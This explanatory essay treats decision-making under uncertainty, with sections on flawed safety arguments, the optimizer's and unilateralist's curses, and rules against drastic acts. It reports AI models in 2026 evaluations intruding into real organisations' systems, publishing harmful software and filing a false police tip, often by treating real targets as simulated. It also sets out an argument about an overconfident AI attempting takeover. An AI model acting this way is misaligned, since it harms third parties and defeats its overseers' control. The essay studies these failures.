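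The operator's experience would correct a bad estimate of harm slowly. An operator with a competence of 0.90 has about ten failures in its first hundred live repairs. There is a 60% chance that all ten are of the two mildest kinds, which have an average loss of about 7.4. An operator that saw only those failures would set its threshold at 0.88 and conclude that its repairs were worth making, although each loses 1.10 on average.

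### When the argument for safety may be wrong

For the most severe failures there may be no record at all, so an agent has to rely on an argument that they are very unlikely. Engineers might calculate, for example, that a live repair has a one in a billion chance of destroying the whole plant. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The overall chance also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, they use the formula

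P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose the engineers' argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk of disaster is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the calculated risk. If destroying the plant does harm of 1,000,000, as in the earlier example, the expected loss per repair rises from 0.001 to about 10. That far exceeds the +0.58 that a live repair is otherwise worth to an operator with a competence of 0.98.

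Nearly all of the 1 in 100,000 risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a smaller calculated risk would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw and the chance that a flaw would mean disaster stayed the same, the total risk would still be 1 in 100,000.

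To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general science, and the model applies it to the case at hand. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the purpose, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

assuming that calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. A calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

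Records of past errors suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers never need retraction, so serious errors are probably more common. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Long arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for an American collider put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year, but it had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

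### Can anyone use numbers that are guesses?

The last two numbers in the formula are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the risk given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of 1%, the total would be only 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for either number. In their example, they use 1 in 1,000 for both, which gives a total of about one in a million.

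They reply in part that a decision may need only a rough range. In the plant, the risk of destruction must stay below about 1 in 1.7 million for repairs to be worthwhile. The operator should therefore abstain whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, since both are too high. If it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it can go ahead only if it has good reason to put the risk of destruction, if there is a flaw, below about 1 in 1,700. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought a figure that low needed its own argument.

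An operator that refuses to guess how likely the engineers' argument is to be wrong, and uses their figure of one in a billion unchanged, has in effect assumed that the argument can't be wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough probabilities based on expert judgment are unavoidable whenever someone has to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on.

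These replies justify making a guess, but not the specific figure of 1%. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The American collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. Part of that case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound. The episode supports the claim that experts overlook flaws, but it also suggests that the chance of disaster when a safety argument is flawed may be small. An agent should base its estimate of that chance on how plausible the route to disaster is. Something like 1% may be reasonable for a pressure vessel but much too high for a kind of matter that may not exist.

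When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, uncertainty about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. With an estimate of 30%, it would be as likely to do either. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't cause a disaster, but Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't therefore forbid it, because without a plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to cause one. The operator should also allow for flaws in its reasons for thinking it safe to leave a fault alone until the next shutdown.

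The formula also applies to doubt about the argument for using it. Even if there were a 90% chance that the engineers' figure needed no correction, the average would be about one in a million, a thousand times their original estimate.

Agents can reduce the chance of a flaw by finding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both are wrong one time in a million, and the risk of disaster falls to about 1 in 90 million. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three layers of argument. First, the black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and damage from natural ones would then have been easier to detect. If they lost their charge as well, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly don't form. But arguments often share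 assumptions, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second argument fails in half the cases where the first does, the risk of disaster is still about 1 in 200,000.

### Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

The developers of nuclear weapons had to estimate the danger of a weapon nobody had built before. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), by 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the heat of a fission bomb could start a fusion reaction in the hydrogen in air and water that would spread across the planet. Some of those involved thought no gain could justify a real chance of this. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance.

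Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast reactions in hot air would release energy with how fast the air would lose it as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the release was faster. They concentrated on nitrogen, the most plausible fuel in air, and where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made spreading more likely. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it at every temperature. They also found that the bombs then under consideration were far too small to heat enough air to the temperatures that worried them.

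"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called its argument against a runaway reaction complex, said that it lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and recommended further work. It also noted that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

The case shows that agents who have never used a power can identify a way it could cause a catastrophe and look for an upper bound before they act. It is poor evidence that such reasoning is generally reliable, because if the reasoning had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the mistake. Hackaday places the report before the first nuclear test in July 1945, but Inside Science dates it to 1946. If the later date is right, the people who approved the test must have relied on earlier versions of the reasoning.

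The Castle Bravo nuclear test, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, had a yield of 15 megatons, far more than predicted. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as 5 to 6 megatons, while Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes the test as the largest American nuclear explosion by yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

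The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction. Lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium in their solid fuel, and they did not realise how much the other isotope, lithium-7, would add to the yield. If they had calculated an upper bound by assuming that all the lithium would react, it would have been higher than their forecast. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had made a similar assumption about nitrogen. The comparison favours bounding a severe loss over forecasting its most likely size, although a bound helps only if the agent has thought of the way the loss could happen.

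Castle Bravo shows that experts can miss something crucial in a well-developed science even when they know the stakes are high. One famous failure can't show how often this happens, and the yield predictions in that test series erred in both directions. According to Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle*, one device fell far short of its predicted yield, while two exceeded theirs more than twofold.

Overestimating the size of some failures doesn't necessarily make up for underestimating others. An explosion weaker than predicted wastes a test, but a stronger one may reach people who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose a failed repair is equally likely to cause a pressure surge half as large as predicted or one and a half times as large, and harm grows with the square of the surge. The average surge is then the same as predicted, but the average harm is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25 times the predicted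 harm.

### Mistaking a real action for a rehearsal

An agent can also estimate the harm as zero because it thinks its action has no real effects. An operator might enter a reckless command on the live plant's control screen, believing it was using the rig. Several AI models acted against real targets during tests in 2026, and their developers investigated whether the models had made this mistake.

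Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six of about 141,000 runs, they gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

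The models misjudged their targets in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned that the internet it could see was simulated. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the whole internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped.

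In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, on the grounds that Claude had believed its targets were part of the simulation. A forum post, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, called for more careful thinking about what models believe when they engage in motivated reasoning, which is reasoning toward a conclusion that suits them. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic named motivated reasoning as one of the problems. In its fuller September analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

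The September analysis tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged only about 1% that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but seldom did so once it had committed to a plan.

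Its answers to questions about harm also changed. When researchers paused the run shortly after the model had decided to publish the software, it acknowledged possible real effects up to 88% of the time. By the time it published, it almost never acknowledged them. At one point, when researchers asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 2% or less.

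Even a 5% chance that the target was real should have been enough to make the agent stop. At those odds, the attack would have been worth making only if the harm to a real target was less than 19 times the gain. The harm from intruding into an outside company's systems is probably much more than 19 times the value of progress in an exercise.

A better estimate might not have changed what Mythos 5 did. Stronger signs that the target was real increased how often the model said it might be, from about 11% to 88% at one point in the run, but the model was no less likely to continue. When researchers stated outright that the model was on the public internet, it never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do so. This suggests two separate problems: the model judged poorly whether the harm was real, and it gave too little weight to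 harm it had said was possible.

Anthropic's methods can't establish what the model believed. The model's answers changed with the wording of the questions, and the transcript, parts of which the researchers edited, might not fully reproduce the original situation. The internal research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it seems, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

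The Hugging Face incident mentioned earlier makes it harder to blame every failure on confusion about simulations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent identified the company as an unrelated third party in its reasoning, but the attack still went ahead.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it tested Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the model often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated, but it also continued after the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In replays from one point in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

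Agents can have unintended effects without attacking anything. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model found a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a false tip. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator's time was wasted.

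An agent that thinks its action is harmless because it is only a rehearsal should allow for a flaw in that argument, as it would for any other safety argument. It can decide beforehand which signs of a real target would make it stop, or have someone who isn't committed to the plan look at the evidence. The timing of the check also matters. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three further turns since the reminder. The operator should therefore confirm that it is on the rig immediately before any command that could do irreversible harm, even if it already checked at the start of the session.

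## How errors in the estimates change the expected value of acting

The operator now has estimates of its chance of success and of the harm a failure would do, and either may be wrong. Some errors cause serious losses, while others of the same size cause none.

### One wrong number at a time

With a gain of 1 and a harm of 20, a live repair is worth 21p − 20. The table shows four cases in which the operator has only one number wrong.

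| The operator's error | Value it expects | What it does | True value of a repair | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a competence of 0.93 for 0.98 | +0.58 | Acts | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| Takes a competence of 0.99 for 0.93 | −0.47 | Abstains | +0.79 | 0.79 |
| Takes a harm of 60 for 20, at a competence of 0.97 | +0.37 | Acts | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| Takes a harm of 20 for 60, at a competence of 0.97 | −0.83 | Abstains | +0.37 | 0.37 |

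An error in the estimate lowers the expected value only if it puts the estimate and the true competence on opposite sides of the action threshold. An operator with a competence of 0.96 that believes it has 0.99 is overconfident but still right to act. When the estimate is on the wrong side, the loss depends on how far the true competence is from the threshold, not on the size of the error. An operator with a competence of 0.93 loses 0.47 per repair whether it believes its competence is 0.96 or 0.99.

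Near the threshold, underconfidence can reduce expected value as much as overconfidence. Further away, overconfidence can do more harm, because an operator that abstains forgoes at most the gain of 1, while one that acts can lose nearly 20 per repair if it almost always fails.

The effect of misjudging competence is easier to see in the failure rate than in the success rate. If an operator believes competence is 0.98 when it is 0.93, the failure rate is 7% instead of 2%, three and a half times what the operator believes. Proportional errors in the failure rate and the harm matter almost equally. At a competence of 0.97, doubling the failure rate from 3% to 6% lowers the value of a repair from +0.37 to −0.26, and doubling the harm from 20 to 40 lowers it to −0.23.

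The operator can also work out how wrong each estimate would have to be to reverse its decision. At a competence of 0.97, or a 3% failure rate, it should abstain if the failure rate is really above 4.8%, or if the harm is really above about 32 rather than the estimated 20. Either number alone can therefore be up to about 60% higher than estimated before the decision changes. That margin is comfortable for a failure rate based on hundreds of trials, but thin for the harm, because half of that estimate came from failures the operator could not list.

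### When uncertainty makes no difference

Uncertainty about its own competence is not in itself a reason for an operator to abstain. The expected value of acting is linear in competence, p, so only the mean of p matters. If p is equally likely to be 0.94 or 1.00, a repair is worth either −0.26 or +1.00, an average of +0.37, which is the same as if the operator knew that p was 0.97. Similarly, the operator can treat a harm that is equally likely to be 10 or 30 as a harm of 20, provided the harm is independent of the failure rate.

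This holds for a single, fixed action when G and L already reflect any aversion to risk and the operator can't learn anything more before it decides. It also requires the correct mean, which an agent can easily get wrong by giving the most likely value instead. An estimate near 1 can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Suppose the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that its competence is 0.98 and a 20% chance that something it hasn't noticed about live work lowers it to 0.80. The most likely value is 0.98, but the mean is 0.944, which gives a repair an expected value of −0.18.

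### Chains of steps

Small errors compound quickly, as the five-step repair showed. Suppose a longer repair has ten steps, each with a true success rate of 0.95, and the operator believes the rate is 0.99. It expects to complete about 90% of such repairs (0.99¹⁰) but will complete only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

At a harm of 20, a 90% chance of success would be too low to justify acting, so suppose this repair risks a harm of only 4, which puts the threshold at 80%. The operator then expects an average of +0.52 per repair but gets −1.01. If the repair had only one step, the same mistake would not have changed the decision, because 95% and 99% are both above 80%.

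For a ten-step repair to be worthwhile at a harm of 20, each step must succeed more than 99.5% of the time. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 600 trials of a step without a failure. About 62 clean repairs contain that many steps, so the operator can't avoid the inspector's requirement by testing the steps one at a time. Noticing its mistakes helps more. If the operator catches and corrects half of its failed steps before they do harm, the success rate of each step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the whole repair succeeds 78% of the time.

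In a chain of steps, uncertainty around a correct mean raises the chance of success. Suppose every step has the same success rate, which is equally likely to be 0.90 or 1.00. The mean is still 0.95, but the chance of completing all ten steps is the average of 0.35 and 1, or about 0.67, compared with 0.60 if the rate were known to be 0.95. The loss in the earlier example came entirely from a mean that was too high.

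### Errors that come together

Errors in p and L often have the same cause. If hidden corrosion has weakened a valve, for example, the valve is more likely to stick during a repair, and the damage is likely to be worse when it does.

Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. The valves may be sound, in which case 1% of repairs fail and a failure does harm of 5. Or they may be corroded, in which case 7% fail and a failure does harm of 35. The operator might average each number separately, which gives a failure rate of 4% and a harm of 20. A repair then appears to be worth

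0.96 − 0.04 × 20 = +0.16.

A repair is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = +0.94 if the valves are sound and 0.93 − 2.45 = −1.52 if they are corroded, which averages to −0.29. The operator estimated both averages correctly but still got the sign of the expected value wrong.

Writing u for the failure rate, the expected harm per repair is

E[uL] = E[u] × E[L] + Cov(u, L).

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the failure rate and the harm rise together. Here it is 0.45, the difference between +0.16 and −0.29. The operator left it out by multiplying the two averages.

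It could have avoided the mistake by asking about the average harm per failure. Seven in eight failures happen with corroded valves, so the average harm is 31.25. This puts the threshold at 0.969, and a competence of 0.96 is below that. An estimate that weights each kind of failure by its share of all failures, like the operator's table of harms, already uses the right average if the shares are correct, but an estimate of the harm to a typical plant does not.

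The covariance can also be negative. Operators may take more care with dangerous equipment, so that 1% of repairs fail where the harm is 35 and 7% fail where it is 5. A repair is then worth +0.61 on average, and using separate averages for the failure rate and the harm would make the operator too cautious. A newly capable agent probably has more reason to expect positive covariance, because overlooking some feature of the task can make failure more likely and leave the agent unprepared to limit the damage.

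### Choosing the option that looks best

So far the operator has been considering one repair. A new ability usually opens up many possible actions, and the agent picks those that look most promising. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing this way makes the chosen actions look better than they are, even when every estimate is right on average.

Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and the highest of several estimates is likely to have a large positive error. In the simplest example in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that takes it at face value will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment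 is about 2.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that it shrinks more slowly than they first reported. The distances and disappointments below are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best of three options |
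|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a distance of 1, an agent chooses correctly about three times in four but should still expect to be disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22.

Suppose the operator could attempt any of 20 live repairs, each with a true competence of 0.93, and that its estimates are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If a manager assigned a repair at random, the operator's estimate for it would average 0.93. If the operator instead picks the repair with the highest estimate, that estimate averages about 0.967, which is above the threshold. There is about a 94% chance that at least one repair will look worth making, although each would lose 0.47 on average. A milder form of the curse applies even to a single repair, because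 the operator makes it only when the estimate is high enough and otherwise abstains.

People seem not to allow for this. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Feiler, Tong and Ivantsova, reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose. The effect was larger when there were more options, when the options were closer in value and when people were less certain of the values. Feiler observed in a 2017 interview, The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler*, that managers often get scolded for overconfidence in the courses of action they have chosen. The theory behind the studies predicts the same overestimation before managers decide, so it need not come from a wish to justify a decision they have already made.

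The curse makes an agent expect too much, but it doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If all the estimates have errors of the same size and the agent must take one of the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice in expectation. The curse does harm when the agent compares an inflated estimate with a value it knows well, such as that of leaving the fault alone.

### Shrinking the estimate

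Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by combining it with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, using the same rule that Moore and Healy used for quiz scores. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The corrected value is the prior mean plus a fraction v/(v + e) of the difference between the estimate and that mean, where v is the variance of the prior and e is the variance of the error. Suppose a new action appears to be worth +3, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and similar actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The corrected value is 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6, so the action still looks better than abstaining but has only a fifth of its apparent value.

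If the prior and the error variances are right, an agent that chooses by the corrected values will get, on average, the value it expects, however many options it compares. Each corrected value is the mean of the true value given the evidence, so picking the largest introduces no bias. Smith and Winkler describe their methods as a disciplined form of scepticism, and suggest that the optimizer's curse may be one reason decision makers distrust the analyses they receive.

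Shrinkage can change which option is best when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar action from the same group appears to be worth +1.5, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its corrected value is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, twice the corrected value of the new action that appeared to be worth +3. Agents usually know least about the value of their newest options, so shrinkage tends to move those options down the ranking.

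The corrected estimate is even lower if new actions usually do harm. With a prior mean of −1 instead of 0, an estimate of +3 becomes −0.2, and the agent should abstain unless its estimate exceeds +4. Rasmusen (1992) used this kind of reasoning to explain why well-run firms can seem conservative. If estimates of an innovation's value are noisy and a random innovation would be worse than the status quo, a manager should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better. The more successful the firm, the larger the apparent improvement it should require. The operator is in a similar position. It estimates that a live repair is worth +0.58, but the newcomers' record suggests −1.10. If it gives the two equal weight, the corrected value is −0.26.

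*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that the correction loses its guarantee when the prior is wrong. If the true values of similar actions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the agent assumes 1, it will correct an estimate of +3 to 0.6 instead of about 0.18, which is still more than three times too high.

One way to find the prior is to infer it from many similar cases. If the estimates have a variance of 5 and the errors a variance of 4, the true values must have a variance of 1. Smith and Winkler used a version of this approach, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) describes a separate paper, published a year after theirs, that did the same. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies the idea to companies that run large numbers of online experiments. Its method combines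 one overall setting for how much to shrink with an adjustment for each experiment, so an unusual result need not shrink as much as the rest. A newly capable agent seldom has many similar cases of its own, so it may have to use other agents' cases, and then it faces the difficulties of choosing a reference class.

### Disagreement without visible noise

An agent can shrink an estimate only if it recognises that the estimate contains error. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considered agents who start from different prior beliefs, reason correctly from them, and try to choose the action most likely to succeed. Each agent is therefore more likely to choose an action whose chances it overrates than one whose chances it underrates.

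Suppose two operators can each use procedure A or procedure B, and both procedures succeed 94% of the time. The first operator believes that A succeeds 98% of the time and B 90%, and the second believes the reverse. Neither is overconfident on average, since each has a mean estimate of 94%. But each chooses the procedure it rates higher, so both expect to succeed 98% of the time and both lose an average of 0.26 per repair. Each also expects the other to do worse, because it sees the other choose the procedure it rates lower.

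Van den Steen showed that the same mechanism leads agents to credit successes to their own choice, blame failures on outside factors, and overestimate their control over the outcome. The first operator, for example, is sure that it chose a good procedure, so when a repair fails it will tend to look for another cause. These biases are familiar signs of vanity, but here they appear in agents with no wish to flatter themselves. The operators could discover their mistake by comparing their beliefs if each treated the other's belief as evidence, but an agent that regards its own prior as simply correct will see no reason to do so.

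Van den Steen's later paper, *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, explains how agents become too sure of their estimates by giving more weight to information whose precision they overestimate and less to information whose precision they underestimate. Suppose two instruments both have an error variance of 4, but the agent believes that one has a variance of 1 and the other 7, so it is right about the average variance. It will weight the readings 7 to 1 and believe that the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.94, when it is really 1.77. This tendency toward overconfidence grows as agents get more data. An agent that underestimates its errors will also shrink its estimates too little. If it believed the error in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, it would correct +3 to 1.5 rather than 0.6.

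### Many agents and one action

Selection also occurs when several agents consider the same action and any one of them can carry it out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. Here the agents all want what is best for everyone, but the most optimistic one determines whether the action is taken.

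Suppose an action has a true value of −1 and each agent's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts wrongly if its error exceeds +1, which has a probability of about 16%. With five agents, the probability that at least one acts is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58.

The danger in the model comes from the number of agents. None of them is selfish or biased, and each would be fairly safe alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

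An agent can correct for the curse without talking to the others by estimating the action's value on the assumption that its own decision matters. Its decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, and their decisions are evidence that the action is bad. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate an agent should require before acting when the values of possible actions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. A single agent should act on any estimate above 0. Each of two agents should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should require an estimate above 1.

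In this model, the higher bar rarely prevents a beneficial action. With four agents and a true value of −1, it lowers the chance that someone acts from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, that chance is still 94%. But to calculate the bar, each agent must know roughly how many others there are, how noisy their estimates are and that they are following the same policy. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often do this calculation.

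Bostrom and colleagues therefore also suggest simpler ways to reach the same result. The agents can pool their information, follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. In the example with five agents and a true value of −1, a majority would wrongly favour acting only about 3% of the time. Where no vote is possible, each agent can choose to act only if it judges that a majority would approve. The agents can keep their own views of the action as long as they let the group decide whether it goes ahead. The general requirement, which Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, is that agents in this situation should become less likely to act alone, to the extent needed to remove the group's bias.

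The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of five agents can veto an action with a true value of +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly veto it. A principle that only discouraged action would make wrong vetoes more likely, so the principle of conformity also discourages lone vetoes.

The main objection to the principle, and the central complaint of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed the principle. But they answer that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures. They add that past societies may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent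 action. The objection is strong where most agents are already too timid, but weaker for an agent that has just gained a dangerous ability, because there may not yet be any custom to hold it back.

The model's assumption of independent errors may fail for AI systems. If five copies of one AI system all make the same mistake, they are in effect one agent, and the chance of a wrong action is nearer 16% than 58%. A vote among them would also offer little protection. The three AI models that Kaddour and colleagues tested before the work began often agreed, and were usually wrong when they agreed.

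### An attempt at takeover by an overconfident AI

One argument about advanced AI applies this kind of selection to an extreme case. Its proponents imagine that progress not much faster than that of the past decade has produced several AI systems that are mostly smarter than any single person. The systems differ widely in how well they judge their own abilities, so before any of them can take over the world, one is likely to believe wrongly that it can. If its goals conflict with humanity's, it may try.

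The proponents expect such a system to be well calibrated about tasks that give it plenty of feedback, such as influencing public opinion, but less so about tasks like fighting a war, which depend on untested ideas of cause and effect. They compare it to a very clever child with unusual resources. A failed attempt might serve as a warning, but it might also set civilisation back by a century or kill everyone, since an AI can do enormous damage without achieving its aim. Their gut reaction is that, on their assumptions, the chance of something like this is more than 10%.

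The strength of the selection depends on the number of systems, a point emphasized in one reply to the argument. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of being wrong enough to attempt the risky action. With five independent systems, the chance that at least one attempts it is about 5%. With 500 independent systems, it is over 99%. If the 500 are copies of a few models, the chance may be much closer to 5%.

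According to the same reply, a system so intelligent is unlikely to be so wrong about its chances. Training would tend to weed out badly calibrated systems, for example because they would lose money when trading. An AI that tried to take over too soon would then more likely have known its chances were poor and accepted the risk. Another suggestion in the reply was that a catastrophic mistake would more probably occur while an AI was helping to design its successors, since verifying that such a design is safe is very hard. Both points have some force, but success at trading is evidence of calibration in a field with rapid feedback, and the original argument concerns fields without it.

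The discussion also covered competition. An AI that expects a rival to take over has less to lose by trying first, even if it judges its own chances correctly. Abstaining then has a negative value, which lowers the threshold for acting. If success is worth +1, failure −1 and losing to a rival −0.8, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 10%. One commenter thought that the systems might avoid this race through a tacit bargain, in which the early ones hold back and whichever finally succeeds respects the others' goals. The proponents answered that such cooperation is probably harder to develop than good calibration, so it would arrive too late to help.

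Other commenters questioned whether a first serious attempt would be a distinct event, since people, organisations and simple AI agents already pursue power with varying success. That makes the prediction hard to test, but the selection effect still operates wherever many agents can attempt something harmful and only the most optimistic do.

### Rules that override the estimate

An operator can respond to all these sources of error in two ways. One is to correct the estimate and then act on it. If the operator has allowed for shared causes, selection and the actions of others, and its mean estimate is still 0.96, a repair has an expected value of +0.16. Requiring an estimate of 0.98 before acting, as an extra precaution, would only forgo that value. On this view, caution means lowering an estimate that is too high, so an agent whose mean estimate is correct needs no further caution.

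The other response is to rule out certain acts even when the estimate favours them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) defends such rules for people because they run on what he calls "corrupted hardware". He argues that humans evolved to believe they were seeking power for the good of the group when they would in fact use it for themselves. A person's sense that it would be right to seize power is therefore poor evidence that it would be. For the good of the tribe, he recommends a rule against cheating to gain power, even when cheating would benefit the tribe.

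A flat prohibition on drastic acts can follow from ordinary expected value. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 drastic acts, of which 10 would do good and 990 would do harm. It approves 90% of the good acts and 10% of the harmful ones, which makes 9 good acts and 99 harmful ones. If a good act gains 1 and a harmful act loses 20, acting on the agent's judgment produces a net loss of 1,971, which the prohibition would avoid. The agent would do better without the prohibition only if it approved fewer than about 1 in 2,200 of the harmful acts while still approving 90% of the good ones.

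An ideal reasoner would not need the prohibition, because it would know these figures and conclude that when it approves an act, it is right only 8% of the time. Yudkowsky accepts this, and describes his position as consequentialism applied to the choice of how to reason. The two responses therefore disagree only about agents that can't make the correction reliably. Such an agent may omit the correction exactly when it matters, because a biased judgment feels like a fact about the world.

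Yudkowsky also considers the case in which killing one innocent person would save five. A person could object that they can never be as certain of the facts as the example requires. He considers this a dodge, since people sometimes do have to make such choices, but he thinks a society of AIs with well-calibrated estimates would be right to sacrifice the one. He thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power evolved specifically in humans and would not appear by itself in a well-designed AI. He adds that a single AI living among people might have further reasons to hold back, such as the example it sets.

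One critic objected that humans with the same flaws would build these AIs and would have to check them. Later systems give the objection some weight. Anthropic listed motivated reasoning among the problems it found in its models, and Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less readily as it went further with its plan. This suggests that current AI systems don't qualify for the exemption Yudkowsky had in mind, though it doesn't refute him, since he was writing about an AI whose designers had succeeded.

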